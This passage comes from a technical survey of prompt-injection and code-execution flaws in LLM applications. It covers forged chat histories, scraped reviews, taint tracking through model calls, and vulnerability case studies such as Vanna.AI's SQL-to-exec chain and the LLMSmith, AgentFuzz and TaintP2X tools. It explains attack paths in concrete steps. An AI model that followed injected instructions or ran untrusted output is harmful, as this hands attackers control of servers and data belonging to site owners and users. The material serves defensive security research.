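Distribution shift better explains why forged assistant messages work. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the assistant's earlier messages no authority of their own, yet forged ones led the OpenAI models to write code in 52 percent of runs with the loose prompt. Here the model could in principle learn to resist them, for example by training on conversations in which its own earlier replies are wrong or out of character.

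### Authenticating the history

The simplest fix is for the server to keep the conversation. The browser then sends only the new question, and the server assigns its role:

```python
# Flawed: the browser supplies the messages and their roles
messages += req["history"]

# Corrected: the server loads its own copy of the conversation
messages += db.load_chat(session.chat_id)
messages.append({"role": "user", "content": req["question"]})
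```

The server must take `chat_id` from the visitor's login or session, rather than from a field the visitor can edit. Otherwise a visitor could open someone else's conversation.

Kaya and colleagues also recommend OpenAI's Threads feature, which stored conversations on the company's servers. That advice is out of date because, according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the company shut down the interface that included Threads on 26 August 2026 and replaced Threads with Conversations.

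A plugin that has to leave the history in the browser can sign it. The server computes a code from each message and a secret key, sends the code with the message, and checks it when the message comes back. A visitor without the key can't produce a valid code for an invented message. But the code should also cover the message's role, its conversation and its place in that conversation. If it covers only the text, a visitor can change a message's role, leave a message out or paste in a genuine reply from another chat.

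Filtering out system messages would still let forged assistant messages through. Authentication also doesn't prevent every misuse of the assistant role. A visitor can ask the bot to repeat a sentence, and if it does, the server will store the sentence as a genuine assistant message.

### Separating reviews from the owner's text

All plugins should put retrieved text in the tool role, but with that change alone, attacks still succeeded up to 33 percent of the time on the Gemini models. Keeping reviews out of the chatbot's material would remove the risk they pose. Taint analysis could in principle trace reviews through a site's code to the chatbot, but Kaya and colleagues doubt that plugin developers have the expertise to set it up.

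They built a simpler tool called UGCBuster. Sites usually keep reviews in their own part of the HTML, so the tool groups a page's text by its position there and asks a language model which groups look like user content, based on clues such as usernames and dates. The site owner can then exclude those parts. In a test on three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right parts and made one false identification, at a cost of about five cents per page.

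Excluding reviews means the bot can no longer tell customers what other buyers thought. The tool also relies on a language model to read untrusted pages, and someone might write a review designed to pass as the site owner's text. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper noted that it had not shown how well the defenses would work against attackers who adapt to them.

To protect tools from hijacking, Kaya and colleagues had a language model rewrite the plugins' instructions to include rules such as using only the preset channel and topics. Attack success fell by 40 to 75 percent. Enforcing these limits in code would be more reliable. The notification tool let the model choose both the channel and the topic. If the program set the channel and accepted only topics on the owner's list, no instruction could make the bot send a stranger's link to the whole company.

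### What the vendors fixed

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight plugins about the unauthenticated history. The makers of P1, P2, P7 and P12 replied within three days. By December, P1's maker had moved conversations to its server and replaced its prompt templates with stricter ones that ban coding.

P2's maker acknowledged the problem but said that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". A server can, however, let visitors edit their own questions and request a new reply without accepting text labeled as coming from the bot or the owner. The plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery but still passes the message on.

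The makers of the other six plugins had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared in November 2025. Those six and P2 ran on about 5,700 sites in total in April 2025. The researchers also told the makers of P1 and P2 about the scraped reviews, but neither did anything about them. P1, the most widely used plugin, therefore still mixed customers' reviews with the owner's text, even though its makers had fixed the history flaw.

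Tools make the remaining flaws more serious. P1 introduced them in February 2025, and by April, 144 of its chatbots were using them, about 2 percent of its sites. Of these, 42 had custom tools, and metadata leaked by P1 suggests that some look up orders or help recover passwords. P1 had fixed the forged-history flaw two months before it added tools, so scraped text is the remaining route to the tools on its sites. P2 and P7 support tools and still accept forged messages, though P7 accepts only forged assistant messages. Kaya and colleagues do not report how many of the roughly 4,000 sites with these two plugins have enabled tools.

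P2 and P7 each already had more than ten CVEs for ordinary web vulnerabilities, so security researchers had looked at them closely, but the history flaw still went unnoticed for nearly two years.

### The history flaw outside the plugins

No one appears to have repeated the plugin survey. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites it for the number of sites but studies a different problem, chatbots whose owners instruct them to steer customers against their interests. Such instructions can do harm, but they are not a prompt construction flaw, because the owner is entitled to write the system prompt.

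In 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners also found a form of unauthenticated history in the chatbot of Eurostar, the train operator. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, the server properly checked only the most recent messages, so a visitor could alter older ones. It also did not verify conversation and message identifiers. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* describes the design, which included a filter and message identifiers, as sensible on paper but weakly enforced on the server.

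The blogger mldangelo disputes the severity of the case, objecting that the testers never reached another customer's data or showed any concrete harm, and that severity depends on what a model can access. This is a fair point about a chatbot that only produces text, and Eurostar's had no connection to customer records. Visitors who forge its history mostly mislead themselves, at the company's expense. The same code becomes dangerous once someone gives the bot a tool, and the person who adds it may not know that the history can be forged.

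Developers can also inherit the flaw from a library. Vercel's AI SDK, a JavaScript library, sends the whole message history from the browser with every request by default, as the database company Upstash explains. Vercel's *Chatbot Message Persistence* shows how to send only the last message, but presents this as a way to reduce the amount of data sent. According to the security firm Aikido, versions of the library before 6.0.170 accepted system messages in that history without warning. An application that forwarded the browser's messages unchanged would therefore let a visitor add to the developer's instructions.

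The library now has a setting that controls whether it allows such messages. Developers should set it explicitly because its default is unclear. Aikido describes a warning, but according to Vercel's notes for version 6.0.188, the library rejects system messages unless the developer allows them. The setting covers only system messages, and forged assistant messages worked almost as well on the live P1 sites.

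Some tutorials teach a design that attackers can exploit without forging a chat history. Merit Systems' *Passing System Prompts from Client to Server* shows developers how to send the system prompt from the browser and have the server read it from the request. Any visitor to a public site built this way can replace the prompt with their own.

Changes to a provider's API can also make an old flaw worse. When Kaya and colleagues ran their tests, a plugin that forwarded a forged system message to Claude usually got an error back. Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 family now accept system messages at certain positions in a conversation, according to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*. A visitor who controls the history can put a forged message in one of those positions, so a plugin that never checked its history could lose the accidental protection of that error when its owner switches to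 one of these models.

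## Whether text placed in a prompt reaches the output

A planted review or forged message does harm only if it changes the model's reply. Suppose the shoe shop's prompt contains a malicious review, but the bot answers a question about opening hours exactly as it would have without the review. The prompt construction is still flawed, but the review doesn't affect what the program does next. To find out which flaws matter, an auditor has to trace data through the model as well as the surrounding code.

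### Why program analysis stops at a model call

Taint analysis follows a value through a function by reading the function's code or by using a data-flow summary, which lists the inputs the result depends on. CodeQL's hand-written descriptions of library functions are such summaries. A summary is easy to write for a function that joins strings, because the result contains every input. But a language model's behavior comes from billions of numerical weights, and no line of code connects a particular input to a particular output.

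Whether text placed in a prompt reaches the output also depends on the prompt's wording. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives three templates that contain the same user query. The first is for translating the query into French, which preserves its meaning. The second is for rating its sentiment from 1 to 5, which leaves only a number. The third is for writing Python code that answers the query, so the user's words help shape the program. An analysis therefore needs a separate summary for each call site, the place in the code where the program calls the model.

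### Clean replies, tainted replies and label creep

Without a summary, an analysis can treat every reply as clean, but it will then miss flows. At the shoe shop's call to `llm.chat`, it would lose track of the customer's question and raise no alert about running the query that comes back. According to Xu and colleagues, the analysis tools CodeQL, Semgrep and FlowDroid do not recognize a model's reply as a source of untrusted data.

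The opposite policy, treating every reply as wholly tainted, misses nothing but causes false alarms. (Some tools start from this policy when they follow a reply to a dangerous operation, as the next section describes, and a later section gives the rule used for model outputs in coding workflows.)

False alarms also carry over to later replies. Suppose the shop bars its bot from looking up orders whenever a reviewer's text may have influenced the conversation. A customer's third question brings one review into the prompt, so the analysis attaches a "reviewer" label to the reply. That reply becomes part of the chat history, so every later reply gets the label too, even one about opening hours. The bot then can't look up orders for the rest of the chat, even if the review had no effect on the model's output.

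Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, called this label creep and considered it bad enough to make systems that assign labels at run time too restrictive for general use. Recent systems for agents still have the problem. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a basic design in which a reply inherits the labels of every message and tool declaration in the input, which it says may be overly conservative. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that labels a command's output with the labels of all its inputs, whether or not they influenced it. Passing labels through a model more precisely is still an open problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026).

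Rearranging the agents has limited benefit. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that pass labeled data to one another, without running any language models. Labels spread less when agents had more direct links, because data passed through fewer agents. They still spread, however, even when every agent could get the data it needed directly from its source.

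### What survives the model

Xu and colleagues studied what happens to individual placeholders, in order to replace the all-or-nothing policies. They started from Python files that Mao and colleagues collected. GPT-5.2 Thinking reconstructed each prompt and generated a plausible value for each placeholder, and GPT-5.2 then generated the output. This produced 9,083 placeholder-output pairs from 4,154 files.

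They sorted the pairs with 24 labels (categories, unrelated to the security labels above) based on two dimensions. The first is how much of the placeholder's information survives:

| Level | What survives | Example | Some of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The exact words | "GDP of France" becomes "The GDP of France is $2.78T" | Fragment Copy, Keyword Echo |
| 3 | The meaning | "fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" | Paraphrase Rewrite, Translation |
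| 2 | The main points | A 500-word document becomes a two-sentence summary | General Summarization |
| 1 | A decision or value | A product review becomes "4" | Computed Number, Binary Decision |
| 0 | Nothing | "You are a helpful assistant" leaves no trace | Ignored, Policy Refusal |

An attacker who controls the placeholder gains different things at different levels. In the France example, the attacker's own words appear in the reply. In the product review example, they don't appear, but the attacker may be able to choose the rating. The attacker gains nothing by controlling the last placeholder, at least in that call.

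The second dimension is the form of the output, which can be ordinary language, structured data such as JSON, or executable code such as SQL. A paraphrase is usually harmless in a sentence, but a paraphrased request inside a database query can change what the database does. Some labels, including JSON-Only Template and Code Snippet, describe the form instead of the level. 45.5 percent of placeholders received more than one label.

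The most common labels were Keyword Echo, at 41 percent, and Content Expansion, at 38 percent, where the model writes new material guided by the input. Four labels (Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities and Policy Refusal) mean that the placeholder's text did not reach the output, and together they cover about 15 percent of pairs. Treating every reply as tainted by every placeholder is therefore correct for about 85 percent of pairs, but the errors on the other 15 percent affect everything downstream.

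GPT-5.2 Thinking assigned the labels, and two authors checked 200 pairs by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with their final labels about as closely, at 0.82.

The score doesn't show that the labels would still be correct under attack. The placeholder values were realistic guesses, and a model that ignores an ordinary review may still follow instructions inserted into one.

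### Using the labels to remove false alarms

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the labels help a taint analysis. They took 62 files that contain a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database, and paired each placeholder with each such operation. In 110 of the 353 pairs, three reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the placeholder could influence the operation through the model's reply.

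Precision in the table is the share of reported flows that are real, recall is the share of real flows that the method reports, and F1 combines the two:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every pair | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Labels alone | 34.6% | 98.2% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reads the code, prompt and reply | 75.9% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| The same, with the labels added to its prompt | 89.7% | 70.9% | 79.2% |
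| Labels filter the pairs, then Opus checks the code | 98.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The labels contribute less to the F1 of 0.923 than they may seem to. Reporting every pair gives 243 false alarms, and filtering by label removes only 39 of them. Most of the rest occur because the code after the call never passes the reply to the dangerous operation, and Opus removes nearly all of those when it checks the code. Xu and colleagues did not test this final check without the label filter. Its F1 alone could have been between about 0.78 and 0.93, depending on how Opus would have judged the 41 pairs that the filter removed.

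They also tried the labels on six prompt injection cases from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework written in TypeScript. They call all six CVEs but give CVE numbers for only two. Each case supplied one pair from before the fix and one from after it. The labels alone were enough to classify all 12 pairs correctly. Every attack counted as Content Expansion before the fix and as Ignored or Policy Refusal after it. This shows that the labels work outside Python. However, the researchers had kept only attacks they could reproduce on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made the vulnerable versions easy to recognize.

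The labels are also useful outside security, for shortening backward slices. A backward slice is the set of code lines that can affect a chosen point in a program, here the input to a model call. If a placeholder doesn't affect the model's reply, a programmer trying to explain that reply can leave out the lines that compute the placeholder's value. This shortened slices by a mean of 1.3 percent across all 295 files, and by a mean of 15 percent across the 26 files where it removed any lines.

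### Sightline

Having a commercial model label one placeholder takes about 13 seconds and costs four cents, too much for a program that makes thousands of calls. Two of the same researchers therefore looked for a cheaper signal inside the model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, build a data-flow summary from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. If a head gives token i the weight a(t, i) when predicting the token after position t, the amount it reads from a placeholder S is:

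```
m(t, S) = sum of a(t, i) over all tokens i in S
```

They prove that if no chain of attention leads from a placeholder to the output, a small change to the placeholder has no first-order effect on the output. The reverse doesn't hold. A model can read a delimiter closely and make no use of it, and a placeholder that it barely reads can, in principle, still decide the answer. Sightline therefore has to learn which readings matter:

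1. It runs the recorded prompt and reply through the model once, without generating anything new.
2. For every head, it records the average and peak reading of the placeholder, and the placeholder's share of what the head reads from the prompt.
3. A logistic regression, trained on labeled calls, turns these numbers into a score.
4. Sightline reports the placeholder as reaching the output if the score clears a threshold.

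Sightline sets its threshold using programs whose real flows are already known. To miss at most 1 percent of real flows, it draws one real flow from each of n groups of related repositories and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold, where k is 0.01 × (n + 1) rounded down. With 1,000 groups, that is the tenth lowest score. The 1 percent limit holds on average, and only if new programs resemble those used to set the threshold, but an attacker has a strong incentive to make them differ.

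The researchers trained Sightline on 8,105 pairs, mostly from the same source as the earlier study, and tested it on new calls from 2,103 other repository groups. They ran four small open models (Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B) and compared Sightline with seven existing methods. One of these, GIF (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much the output would shift if the input changed slightly.

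The table gives the range across the four models. Accuracy is the mean of the F1 scores for flows and non-flows. "False flows removed" is the share of non-flows that a method discards when calibrated to miss 1 percent of real flows. The last column gives the chance that a method scores a real flow above a non-flow, using only the replies about which the model was most certain. Guessing would give 50 percent.

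| Method | Evidence | Accuracy | False flows removed | Most certain replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | Attention, head by head | 81–87% | 44–66% | 91–96% |
| Replacement | Swap the value for another | 79–81% | 15–22% | 87–90% |
| ContextCite | Remove random parts | 77–79% | 15–19% | 89–90% |
| Leave-one-out | Remove the placeholder | 75–79% | 13–19% | 84–89% |
| RTBAS | Attention and gradients | 73–74% | 15–29% | 83–89% |
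| AT2 | Weighted attention | 71–76% | 1–38% | 88–89% |
| AttnTrace | Strongest attention | 65–70% | 22–27% | 79–86% |
| GIF, over 32 tokens | Sensitivity to small changes | 60–68% | 1–12% | 63–75% |

Sightline's lead is largest in removing false flows, the measure that matters for label creep. It takes only 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. When the same text appeared three times in a prompt, leave-one-out did barely better than guessing on some models, because removing one copy left the others in place. Sightline still ranked at least 99 percent of these cases correctly.

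Three commercial models supplied the answers treated as correct in most of these tests, so if Sightline made the same mistake as the models, it would be scored as right. The researchers also planted unique names, words, numbers and web addresses in prompts. Sightline detected all 476 that reappeared in replies, but this shows only that it detects copying.

Closed models' attention isn't accessible, so Sightline has an open model reread their prompts and replies. This worked about as well as having a model read its own calls, but in the test the same four small models stood in for closed ones, with reasoning turned off. The method may work less well on a large commercial model whose reply depends on hidden reasoning.

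In a test on AgentDojo with a Qwen3-8B agent, Sightline removed half the label creep when calibrated to miss 5 percent of real flows. A policy that blocked consequential tool calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls.

### When the reply is only yes or no

Suppose the shoe shop uses a model to decide whether to grant refunds:

```python
reply = llm.chat([
    {"role": "system", "content":
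        "Does this request meet our refund policy? Answer yes or no."},
    {"role": "user", "content": request_text}])
if reply == "yes":
    refund(order)
```

The roles are correct, and the reply contains nothing that the customer wrote. Yet a customer who gets the model to follow an instruction in the request can choose the answer. Copying means that the input's words reappear in the output, whereas influence means that a different input could have produced a different output. Security depends on influence:

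| Method | Does it count the customer's text as reaching "yes"? |
|---|---|
| Treat replies as clean | No |
| Look for copied text | No |
| Treat replies as tainted | Yes, along with every other placeholder |
| The 24 labels | Yes, as a Binary Decision |
| Remove the text and compare | Only if "yes" becomes less likely without it |
| GIF | Yes in principle, but the measured flow can be close to zero |
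| Sightline | Yes, though it misses some cases |

Removing the text to test its influence fails if the model tends to answer "yes" to an empty request. The attacker's text then seems to make no difference, even though an honest request might have received a "no". *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses removal more safely. If the model does nearly as well without the untrusted documents, the system discards the original reply and generates a new one from the trusted documents alone. This method can't help the refund program, because the customer's request is its only evidence.

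GIF has difficulty because a model that is certain of its answer barely reacts to small changes. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two possible answers. Let u be 1 for the recorded text and −1 for an opposite text, and let the model answer "yes" with this probability:

```
P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u))
```

At u = 1, the model gives "yes" almost all the probability, and the slope of the log-probability is about 0.00000004. A method that measures small changes therefore finds almost no flow, even though the answer is "no" at u = −1. Such certainty is common in real programs, where Qwen3-8B left less than 1 percent of the probability to other tokens in one in five replies. Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall for GIF, but they measured it on tests of injection and data leaks in agents.

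Sightline counts prompt text as flowing to the output when it decides the model's answer. In one real call with a short answer, it correctly reported the query that decided the answer and excluded a delimiter. It still misses more flows when the model is most certain of its reply. In a test on Qwen3-8B where each method was set to miss 5 percent of flows overall, Sightline missed 10 percent of those behind the most certain replies, while GIF missed 27 percent.

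Even a perfect influence detector would flag every refund decision, because the customer's request should affect the answer. In an example from Štorek and colleagues, a hiring assistant recommends an unqualified candidate because of an instruction in the CV. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the instruction and 27 to the employer's criteria. That pattern is suspicious, but someone still has to decide how much influence a CV should have. The 24 labels and Sightline don't separate a good argument from an injected instruction either.

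An analysis also has to follow the influence through the program's own code. `refund(order)` takes nothing from the reply, so an analysis that follows only values would stop at the `if` statement, even with a perfect summary of the model call. Sabelfeld and Myers call this an implicit flow. In their example, a program sets a public variable to 0, then changes it to 1 if a secret number is odd. The program never copies the secret number, but anyone who reads the public variable learns whether that number is odd.

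*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) raises the same objection to the confidentiality guarantee in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which does not account for control flow that depends on data. The standard remedy is to give everything inside the branch the label of the value that decided it. The refund is then attributed to the customer. Code after the `if` statement runs regardless of the answer, so a static analysis can drop the extra label there and avoid some of the label creep.

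## Model output passed to code, databases and shells

The refund program let an attacker choose only between two outcomes that the shop had written. Many applications instead ask the model for a database query, a Python program or a shell command (an instruction to the operating system), then run whatever it returns.

An application has this flaw if it uses its own permissions to run a model reply that untrusted text influenced. The fourth flaw in the shoe shop's bot (CWE-1426) is an example, because the program sends any reply that begins with `SELECT` to the database.

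### How it differs from a flaw in the prompt

This flaw gives the model's reply too much authority over the program. It can occur without a prompt construction flaw, which gives untrusted text too much authority over the model, and vice versa. If the shop put the display name and the reviews in the correct roles, the bot would still run any query that a customer got it to write. If the bot only displayed its replies, a malicious display name could change what the customer reads but not the database. In *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), the software company JFrog calls an injection "isolated" if the model's output stays on the screen and "integrated" if the model can trigger commands or decisions.

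Together, the two flaws can let an attacker use a chat message to achieve remote code execution (RCE), which means running code of their choice on someone else's server. The first flaw lets the attacker influence what the model writes, and the second lets that text run with the program's access to files, passwords and databases.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) argues that the model usually gives attackers a way to exploit an old weakness, such as SQL injection, rather than creating a new one. In one of the paper's examples, a visitor asks a chatbot in plain language for everything in the user table, and the model writes the query without the visitor overriding any instruction. The fault is that the program runs the query with access to every table, when the visitor should not have that access.

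Whether running code from a model's reply is a flaw can depend on where the program runs. The library Vanna.AI, for example, works in notebooks on a programmer's own computer, on web servers and in Slack bots. A programmer in a notebook can already run any Python code, so running the model's code adds no new power, provided that nobody else's text reaches the prompt. On a public web server, running the model's code gives strangers control of the machine.

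### LangChain's calculator

An early case is CVE-2023-29374, which affected LangChain up to version 0.0.131. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) places the flaw in `LLMMathChain`, a component that answered mathematical questions. Because models of the GPT-3.5 generation were unreliable at mathematics, the component asked the model to write a short Python program, ran it with `exec`, which executes text as code, and returned the result. Anyone who could submit a question could therefore ask for a program that did something other than mathematics.

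LangChain later replaced `exec` in its calculator with numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. This was the right kind of fix because a calculator only needs to do arithmetic. But numexpr's own evaluation function could also run Python code, so LangChain 0.0.245 received another CVE identifier, CVE-2023-39631.

### Vanna.AI, from question to executed code

Vanna.AI lets people query a database in plain language and see the answer as a chart. JFrog reported in June 2024 that a question could make it run arbitrary code, a flaw numbered CVE-2024-5565. This simplified version of the code shows the path:

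```python
sql = llm.chat(sql_prompt(question))                     # 1
table = db.run(sql)                                      # 2
system = (f"This table answers the question '{question}'. "
          f"The query was: {sql}. "
          f"Column types: {table.dtypes}")               # 3
code = llm.chat([
    {"role": "system", "content": system},
    {"role": "user", "content": "Write code to chart the table."}])  # 4
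exec(code)                                               # 5
```

1. Vanna puts the visitor's question into a prompt that asks the model for an SQL query.
2. It runs the query on the database.
3. Unless someone has turned charts off, it starts a second prompt and copies the question and the query into the system message.
4. It puts the developer's fixed request for chart code in the user message.
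5. It takes the Python code from the reply and runs it with `exec`.

The second prompt swaps the roles, putting the visitor's words under the developer role and the developer's request under the user role. A model that prioritizes instructions by role would therefore follow the visitor's words over the developer's request.

The first prompt was a partial obstacle. When JFrog asked the model to disregard its instructions and laugh, the database rejected the reply because it wasn't SQL, and the process stopped before the chart. But a valid query can simply return a fixed piece of text. JFrog got the model to write one whose text contained instructions for the second prompt. Vanna ran the query without error and copied it into the system message. The model then added a command to the chart code, and the server listed its files. (The test used a 2024-generation model.)

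The first reply would have passed a check for valid SQL. The query was harmless to the database, but it became untrusted data again when Vanna put it into another prompt. A taint analysis would therefore have had to follow it through two model calls.

Moving the question and the query out of the system message would fix the prompt construction flaw, but Vanna would still run any code the model wrote. Vanna's maintainer responded by publishing a guide to hardening installations, which protects only users who follow it.

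The flaw also has a second number, CVE-2024-5826, because another researcher, Tong Liu, found it independently. A count of CVEs therefore counts it twice.

### LLMSmith: searching frameworks and the apps built on them

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader search for such flaws. The researchers built a tool called LLMSmith to examine 11 frameworks, the libraries developers use to build LLM applications. The tool starts at functions that run code, such as `exec`, and traces their callers back to a function that app developers would use. It does not track data, so the researchers checked the results by hand.

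LLMSmith found 51 chains of calls, of which 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution. From these, the researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities in ten frameworks, and an attacker could trigger 17 of them with a prompt. Developers confirmed 17 of the 20, and 13 received CVE numbers. Among the frameworks, only AutoGPT ran generated code in a Docker container, which isolates the code from the rest of the machine.

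The researchers then tested 51 web apps. To find apps with public code, they searched GitHub for six vulnerable functions from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI. The search returned 453 repositories, but only 24 had a usable public app that called one of the functions. The researchers found the other 27 apps by searching app directories and social networks for descriptions resembling those of the first group.

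Attacks succeeded on 17 of the 51 apps, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection. They worked on 14 of the 24 apps with public code and 3 of the other 27. On 14 apps, an attacker could gain lasting control of the server.

The 34 failures are weak evidence of how well developers protect their apps, because 13 of the apps malfunctioned and ten couldn't run code at all. Excluding those 23 apps, the success rate is 17 out of 28. Only two of the 34 had clear protection against harmful code. The apps date from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, so this success rate shouldn't be applied to current models.

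### AgentFuzz: testing agents with generated prompts

Finding a chain of function calls doesn't prove that an attacker's text can pass through it. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) used fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs.

The AgentFuzz tool first uses CodeQL to find dangerous calls and the functions that lead to them. A language model uses the names of those functions to write a request that should make the agent call them. AgentFuzz tracks which code runs and adjusts the request to get closer to the dangerous call. If a condition in the code prevents the request from getting there, AgentFuzz finds a value that satisfies the condition and adds it to the request. Finally, it adds a harmless test command and checks whether the command reaches the dangerous function.

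Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of them and confirmed by hand that all were exploitable. By publication, 23 had CVE numbers. On the same agents, LLMSmith's precision was about 3 percent, because it reports chains of calls without checking whether an attacker can control the data.

One popular agent's search tool, which had permission checks, passed part of its input to `eval`, another function that executes text as code. Unlike Vanna, this tool did not need generated code, so an operator would not recognize the danger from its name or purpose.

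The 20 agents contained 828 dangerous calls, about 4 percent of which led to a reported vulnerability. The researchers reviewed 83 of the calls that AgentFuzz had not reported. In 78, the user could not control the input. Another four had strict checks, such as one in BiSheng that let only certain numbers reach `eval`. The remaining call was vulnerable, but exploiting it took two messages, one to store the attack and another to trigger it.

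One miss in a sample of 83 suggests about ten missed vulnerabilities overall, but the sample is small enough that there could be as many as 50. If there were ten, AgentFuzz found a little over three-quarters of the vulnerable calls. That is useful, but the researchers are generous to call it "high recall".

### TaintP2X: scanning thousands of repositories

Fuzzing requires a working copy of each agent, which limits how many programs researchers can test. In *TaintP2X*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, He, Wang and colleagues used static analysis instead. Their tool treats every model reply as tainted and checks whether it reaches any of 236 functions that run code, query databases, open files or send requests.

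This produces many false alarms, so in a second step a language model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews the results. It discards a path if the developer wrote the whole prompt in advance, since an attacker can't influence the reply in that case. It also looks for checks along the path that make the reply safe. But the tool counts a function's parameters as user-controlled, which won't always be true.

He et al. collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that both call a model and contain a dangerous function, then analyzed the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. They report 101 tainted paths in 75 repositories. Of these paths, 74 lead to code or shell commands, 15 to files, nine to network requests, two to emails and one to a database.

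The number of false positives is less clear. The paper's error breakdown lists 78 true positives and 36 false positives, which match neither the 101 paths nor the 75 repositories. By those figures, about 32 percent of the reports were wrong. Some false positives came from functions that only resembled model calls, and others from checks that the tool failed to recognize.

He and colleagues sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. The researchers don't say how many of the other 33 reports the developers rejected and how many they ignored, so 7 out of 40 doesn't measure precision. The researchers left some of the remaining paths unreported because those paths were in test code, had little impact or already had a public warning.

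Of 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X detected 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. AgentFuzz could run on only 12 of the 35, so its score is misleading. The set includes the Vanna flaw twice, once under each of its two CVE numbers.

### Which rates can be generalised

The three studies give very different rates, mainly because they chose their programs differently:

| Tool | How the researchers chose programs | Programs | Programs with a reported flaw |
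|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | Web apps that called risky framework functions, or resembled apps that did | 51 | 17 (33%) |
| AgentFuzz | Popular GitHub agents with a web service and over 1,000 stars | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| TaintP2X | GitHub projects with at least 50 stars, a model call and a dangerous function | 4,772 | 75 (1.6%) |

LLMSmith's 33 percent can't be generalised to all LLM applications, because the researchers looked for apps that were likely to be vulnerable. The result does show that flaws in frameworks reach live products.

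The AgentFuzz figure fairly describes popular open-source web agents around the start of 2025, but it is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, which often have no tools. Even if the 20 agents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent.

TaintP2X has by far the largest sample, but every project in it already contained both a model call and a dangerous function. In many of these projects, the two are probably unconnected. The tool also misses some flaws and supports only Python. Its 1.6 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate for Python projects that contain both, and the rate would probably be lower across all projects that call a model.

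### Root causes in vulnerability reports

Researchers can learn what goes wrong from vulnerability reports without running or scanning each program. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 records for 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. They read the descriptions, attacks and patches to find cases where a model played a part.

The first version of the study, from May 2026, counted 205 such cases, or 7 percent. A revised version counts 41, or 1.4 percent, and puts other flaws in the software around models into a separate class. The first version included any attack that harmed a model, even if the attack did not pass through the model's output. Its count therefore included 19 cases of unsafe deserialization, in which a program turns stored data back into objects without checking it, and ten in which an attacker could exhaust a system's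 resources.

Code injection was still the largest group among the 205 cases, with 31. Another 17 could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and 12 could let an attacker's script run in a web page.

Shen, Dai and colleagues, in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, classified 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular agent apps by cause. In 52, the app passed model output to a tool without adequate checks. Only three came from unsafe user input in a prompt template. This doesn't mean that flawed templates are rare, because someone who reports a server takeover will naturally name the function that ran the code. (A later section gives totals across vulnerability databases.)

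### Comparing the fixes

Shen and colleagues sort maintainers' repairs into six kinds: security warnings, moving risky code to an experimental package, removing the feature, filtering, isolation, and replacing the code with a safer design. The first two leave the dangerous code in place. LangChain's experimental package, for example, later received its own code injection CVE. The table compares the main technical options, along with human approval:

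| Fix | When it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of dangerous functions | Rarely | The list misses one |
| Allowlist of permitted values or operations | The task needs only a few | Strict rules block legitimate uses |
| Parameterised query | The developer writes the query | The model writes the whole query |
| Sandbox | It holds no secrets and has little network access | Code escapes or finds a password inside |
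| Human approval | Reviewers understand each action | Tired reviewers approve everything |
| Removing the feature | Always, for that feature | Users lose it |

He and colleagues describe a blocklist in AnyNode, a component for the image-generation program ComfyUI. The blocklist banned the usual Python functions for running code and opening files but missed another standard way to write a file, which the researchers used.

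Checks also have to examine the final value the program will use. The coding tool gpt-engineer tried to keep edits inside one folder by adding the folder's name to the start of each path. But a path can contain steps back up to a parent folder, which the operating system follows after the check. The researchers used such a path to make the tool write a file elsewhere on the machine. Converting the path to its final form before checking it would have prevented this.

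A parameterised query helps only if the developer writes the command. The shoe shop can arrange this by asking the model for an order number instead of SQL:

```python
# Flawed: the model writes the whole query
if reply.startswith("SELECT"):
    return show_table(db.run(reply))

# Corrected: the shop writes the query, the model supplies a number
if re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]{1,10}", reply):
    return show_table(db.run(
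        "SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
        (int(reply), customer.id)))
```

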